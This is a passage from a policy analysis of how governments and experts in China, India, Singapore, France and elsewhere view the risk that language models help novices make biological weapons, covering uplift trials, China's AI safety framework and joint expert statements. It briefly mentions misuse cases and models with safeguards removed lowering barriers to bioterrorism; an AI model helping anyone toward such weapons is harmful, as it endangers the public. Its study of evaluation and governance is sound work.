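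Opinion in these arguments often seems to divide by profession. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson complains about the reaction to the five cases of misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. He found that people with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger in the cases, while academics tended to play them down. He has campaigned for years against risky virus research, so his account isn't neutral, but the same split appears among the people Olvera describes.

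### Where the trials took place

American and British organisations ran all the main trials and tests.

| Study | Who ran or paid for it | Effect of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Class exercise, 2023 | MIT | No comparison group |
| Attack planning, 2024 | RAND | Not significant |
| GPT-4 study, 2024 | OpenAI | Not significant |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio | Models beat most experts, but no test of novices |
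| Protocol tests, December 2025 | British government | Models reliably write protocols |
| Computer-based tasks, February 2026 | Scale AI, a San Francisco company, and SecureBio | About 3.5 times the accuracy |
| Laboratory trial, February 2026 | Active Site, with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Small and uncertain |

AI developers helped pay for the laboratory trial through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also advised on it. Hong and colleagues say that their funders had no authority over the design. The advisory board also included Kathleen Vogel, who had criticised American analysts for overlooking the skills needed to make weapons. She probably hoped for a different result from the one the companies wanted, which is some protection against a biased trial.

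These studies come from a small group of researchers, though. Götting helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, co-wrote the study of computer-based tasks and sat on the committee that checked attendance in the laboratory trial. Nothing suggests that he influenced the results improperly, but a government that treats the three findings as unrelated would overestimate how many people have studied the question.

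The doubters also come largely from the United States and Britain. The biotechnology commission is an American body. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Endy, Batalis and Olvera all work for American institutions, and most contributors to Peppin and colleagues' review worked in the United States or Britain. The trials that found no significant uplift came from RAND, OpenAI and Active Site. If doubt were enough to keep a country from taking up the issue, the United States should have been among the last to do so. Doubt could still explain why other governments did less, but only if their officials found the sceptics' case more convincing than American and British officials did.

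## What governments and experts elsewhere say

If officials elsewhere found the sceptics more convincing than American and British officials did, their texts should show it. Only explicit disbelief fully fits the idea that other countries examined the evidence and doubted it, though ranking the risk low and giving reasons would come close.

### China's official texts and its specialists

In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on weapons policy, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In the section on biosecurity, the government warns that new biotechnologies "face greater risks of misuse and abuse" and promises to combat bioterrorism, but doesn't mention AI. It does mention AI in the next section, on chemical weapons, where it calls the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent concern.

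China is probably concerned about AI's effect on biological risk, although the white paper treats biology as a worry without mentioning AI's effect on it. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, notes that Chinese government bodies have referred to AI-driven biological risks elsewhere. It suggests that in the white paper the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had hosted with the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

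In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, China's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, issued guidance called the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework also warns that extremists and terrorists might get such knowledge from AI systems, which is very close to the American and British fear.

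China's framework instead tells developers to keep sensitive data on biological weapons out of training. That measure was in the first version, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), and the 2025 version kept it. China Daily reported the drafters' explanation that developers often train models on broad collections of data that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. A regulator who relies on removing data doesn't need to know how much a chatbot helps a novice, and so has less reason to fund trials. But removing data doesn't fully address the drafters' worry about retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, because a model can retrieve material it wasn't trained on.

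The framework isn't binding, and it covers biological weapons only as part of one of nearly thirty risks. China's binding AI rules have mostly been about politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer don't expect that to change. They still take the framework fairly seriously because it seems to be written mainly for a Chinese audience, not to impress foreigners. The government released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later.

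Another official text suggests that AI-enabled biological risk is a low priority. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that helps to set AI standards, published a 58-page report on AI safety that didn't discuss biological weapons. AI Safety in China found this surprising, because the academy's president had spoken publicly about the importance of such risks. The academy ranks risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-low priority, since the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. An official who applied the same method to biological weapons could easily give them the same priority.

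Some Chinese specialists are asking the same questions as the British institute. In August 2026 CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, released a recorded discussion called *AI × Bio*. Its introduction asks how to go beyond testing whether a model refuses and measure "the real capability uplift AI provides to users". The listed topics include a system of "yellow line" and "red line" thresholds. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute where one of the guests works, had published such a system with Concordia AI in July 2025. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. In its first assessment, the laboratory found no model past a red line but couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI were in much the same position in the summer of 2025.

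Comparisons of what American and Chinese experts say provide limited evidence here. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. One quotation, from four American senators, mentions biological weapons, and none of the Chinese quotations does. But the Chinese search terms were "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match people's), which would miss most writing about pathogens, and Wasil and Durgin say that their search wasn't meant to be systematic. Such a search could miss texts like a later essay by Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, in which she warns that AI models with their safeguards removed could lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism.

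### An explicit doubt from India

The most direct doubt comes from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. In *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, Ramakrishnan (2024) judged that AI in its current form was "unlikely to catalyse the development of biological weapons".

American sceptics also give her technical reasons, mainly that laboratory work needs skill, equipment and materials. Some experts still give these reasons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of her evidence was American too. She cited RAND's planning exercise, OpenAI's tests, and the class exercise at MIT, which a biodefence expert had told her was poorly designed.

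Her argument about who would attack is more specific to India. She thinks the country's greatest threats come from ethnic nationalists and separatists, who want popular support or international recognition and could lose it by spreading disease. American and British warnings more often describe lone offenders or apocalyptic cults. Two governments could therefore accept the same trial results and reasonably disagree about how much they matter.

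This argument has two weaknesses. A contagious pathogen released by a cult in another country could still reach India, and the list of likely attackers may be too short. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing ricin for an Islamist plot. This is only an accusation, and ricin can't cause an epidemic, but the alleged plotter wasn't a separatist seeking recognition.

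Like the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg, Ramakrishnan thinks that alarm can attract attackers, and she wants India to emphasise how hard the work is. An official who agreed with her would have a good reason to say little in public about AI and biology, however worried he was. But if AI made the work much easier, the reassurance would be false, and an attacker could find that out by trying.

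She considered the subject important enough to recommend compulsory synthesis screening, Indian exercises to test what AI models could do for an attacker, and an AI safety institute that covered biosecurity. She wrote that the misuse of AI in biology had fallen into a "policy vacuum" in India. By her account, the government hadn't taken up the subject at all, so it hadn't weighed the danger and dismissed it.

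Her brief also came out before the larger trials of 2025, and she has since signed a much more worried joint statement. She was speaking for herself, not for the Indian government. None of the Chinese texts rejects the danger as directly as she did, so there is little support for the idea that other countries examined the evidence and doubted it.

### Concern in Singapore, Ghana and Australia

Researchers at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a university think tank, largely share the American view. In *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025) worry about "novice uplift". Their evidence includes OpenAI's forecast that its models would reach High capability in biology, a World Economic Forum report and several NTI publications.

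A Singaporean policy school repeated an American company's warning and kept its vocabulary, as one would expect from policy diffusion. Trajano and colleagues may have had good reasons to find the warning convincing, but they did no tests of their own, so their report isn't independent evidence.

One of their examples is Moremi Bio, a drug discovery system that they say could be used to design a protein more toxic than the nerve agent sarin. Its developers in Ghana had tested it for this danger themselves, though their toxicity figures were computer predictions, not laboratory measurements. Still, the explanation based on frontier developers wouldn't lead anyone to expect a small African developer to examine its own system for this risk.

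In Australia, Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* calls the danger from open models "largely neglected" and argues that the United States and China should agree on standards for managing it. Goldsmith says the article builds on discussions at the Livermore workshop in California, so this concern too has an American source.

### France and continental Europe

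In their best-known objection to strict AI rules, France and Germany, along with Italy, opposed binding rules for general AI models in the European Union's AI Act in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Their objection wasn't about biology, and an official could share it while believing everything that American officials said about biological weapons.

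France, Germany and the other 25 EU members approved the final text of the AI Act in February 2024, including its passage on biological weapons. This is only weak evidence that they were concerned about the risk, since a government may accept one passage in a long law because it wants the rest.

France set up its own AI institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by bringing together four existing bodies that specialise in cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and online platforms. None of them works mainly on biology, which suggests that INESIA's priorities differ from the British institute's. But the prime minister's national security secretariat, which oversees INESIA, also plans for chemical and biological attacks and so has relevant specialists.

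French specialists disagree with each other much as Americans do. A Mistral employee co-wrote Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), from the Paris non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, calls biological weapons made with AI a "qualitatively different threat class", because pathogens can copy themselves and spread worldwide.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives an example of experts underestimating AI progress. A group of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology predicted that AI wouldn't match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later tests showed that it already had. This is a fair warning to doubters in any country who base their case on what models couldn't do when they wrote. It is a weaker response to people who doubt that a novice could do the laboratory work, because the tests were done on a computer.

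### Natural outbreaks and weak laboratories

A government can give AI-enabled biological risk low priority because other biological dangers seem closer. In March 2026 the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore published a report on China's biosecurity system by a fellow based in China. The report treats the SARS epidemic of 2003 as the turning point. Soviet defectors had made American and British officials worry about biological weapons, as had the anthrax letters in the American case, while Chinese officials were responding to an epidemic that exposed weak disease surveillance and poor laboratory procedures. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and caused a small outbreak that killed one person.

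China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 covers infectious disease, laboratories, genetic resources and invasive species as well as bioterrorism. The Asia CHS report lists deliberate misuse after epidemics, laboratory safety and risky research, under the same heading as "Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks". Chinese also has one term, 生物安全, for both biosafety and biosecurity, so an official can discuss the subject at length without having terrorists in mind.

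Trajano and colleagues stress that Southeast Asia has dense populations and recurrent outbreaks, and note that a Singaporean agency uses AI to anticipate dengue fever. Health ministries in the region may see AI mainly as a way to fight disease.

Better surveillance and faster vaccines help against any outbreak, so the usual argument is that governments don't have to choose between preparing for engineered outbreaks and natural ones. But synthesis screening and chatbot tests do nothing about dengue, and a poor country that pays for them has to take the money from something else. The case for that spending then has to be that one engineered epidemic could do more harm than decades of ordinary ones, and published estimates of how likely such an epidemic is vary enormously.

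### Access to technology

In its white paper, the Chinese government accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". The complaint has some basis in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Xiao says that developing countries struggle to access biological databases they need for safety. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred researchers in China and five other countries from its controlled-access data, which mostly covers human genetics and health.

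AI adds another kind of restriction, because a biologist in a country that Anthropic blocks loses an assistant for vaccine work as well as for anything dangerous. Countries can also lack access to knowledge about the risk itself. AI Safety in China describes a November 2025 report, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, that criticised how few countries take part in cross-border safety tests of leading models. The report called for a system centred on the United Nations.

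*Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, criticises the Chinese version of this argument, objecting that the white paper puts "development rights" above Western-led non-proliferation norms. Beijing's position is also somewhat inconsistent, because China says in the white paper that it is strengthening its own export controls on dual-use biological items. Beijing seems to object less to controls than to other governments deciding who faces them.

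The access argument is a complaint about who bears the burden of safeguards, so a government can accept the evidence that the danger is real and still resist American rules on these grounds.

### The missing inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether members obey it. In the white paper, China calls for a legally binding agreement with "an effective verification mechanism", and Xiao lists the lack of one among the main weaknesses of current governance. Officials who share this view may find it odd that the US government worries so much about amateurs using chatbots when it rejected a system of inspections for governments in 2001.

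Inspections would do little about amateurs, who wouldn't declare a secret laboratory. But governments have far more skill and money than any amateur, and AI could help them too.

In an August 2025 commentary, the Singaporean researchers at RSIS made a more modest proposal that South-East Asian countries voluntarily share their policies and ethical guidelines on AI and biology. They describe this as "transparency over verification". Governments would find it much easier to accept than inspections, but a government could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

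The American position has also changed. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI Safety in China describes this as possible common ground with Xiao's proposals for cooperation through the United Nations.

### Distrust since Iraq

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, other governments had good reason to distrust American and British warnings about biological weapons. Politics still affects how countries respond to accusations about these weapons. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its claims about American military biological activities in Ukraine. Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Norway, abstained.

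There is much less evidence that Iraq has shaped views on AI. Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for doubt, but Iraq isn't one of them. France and Germany led the European opposition to the invasion, but both approved an AI law that mentions biological weapons.

The case against Iraq depended on secret sources, whereas much of the evidence on AI is public, and any competent government can test an open-weight model for itself. This is a good reply to general distrust, but foreign officials still have to take companies' unpublished results and MI5's warning largely on trust.

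### Joint statements

Experts from countries with different official positions have signed several statements together. The AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI convened, produced the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. NTI (2025) announced an event on the statement for a Biological Weapons Convention meeting that August. In December a separate group published INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR is a non-profit with offices in Geneva and the United States.

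NTI also issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The statement came out of unofficial talks in Beijing in November 2025, according to NTI.

The latest statement is from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") describes the April 2026 meeting at the Royal Society in London.

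| Statement | Who convened it | Who paid | Who took part, besides Americans and Britons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | NTI | Not stated | Signatories from China, India, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, Norway and France, among others |
| INHR recommendations | INHR and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, which funded the wider dialogue on military AI | Endorsers in China, India, Russia, Poland, Switzerland and Guinea |
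| CACDA and NTI | The two organisations | Not stated | Chinese experts |
| London declaration | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unclear | Chinese and Canadian scientists, among others |

The AIxBio Global Forum statement predicts that AI will lower the barriers for attackers and increase the harm they could do. It says that without better safeguards, a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature could be feasible "within the next few years". Ramakrishnan signed it, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Oyewale Tomori, a Nigerian virologist. Ramakrishnan's signature doesn't necessarily contradict her earlier brief, which warned that future tools might present severe threats. About half of the 43 signatories work for American or British organisations.

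INHR's working group was more concerned with preserving access. Its recommendations aim to address the risks "without unduly limiting" the technology, and they call on governments to concentrate on harms that could affect the whole world. But they also ask governments to consider limiting open access to some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a plant science laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United Services Institution of India. French experts took part in the wider dialogue, but no French organisation is among the endorsers, and INHR notes that the text doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

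After talks, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported "significant agreement on the nature of the biosecurity risks" and called for mandatory synthesis screening, which went further than Britain's requirements at the time. In the same month as the talks, the Chinese government published a white paper whose biosecurity section did not mention AI.

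In London, the scientists called on governments to recognise the spread of AI cyberattacks and biological misuse as a shared threat. They also warned that people with limited technical ability might have some of a state's hacking powers within a year, but that forecast did not cover biological misuse.

Western organisations convened or co-convened all four, so the statements partly reflect the spread of ideas from the United States and Britain. People who accept such invitations are also likely to be interested in the danger already. But Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists Yao and Zhang among the four founders of the London series, and two of its five meetings took place in China. CACDA has close ties to the Chinese foreign ministry and would be unlikely to sign something the ministry opposed. The Chinese government therefore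 at least tolerates this view of the risk, even though its own white paper leaves it out.
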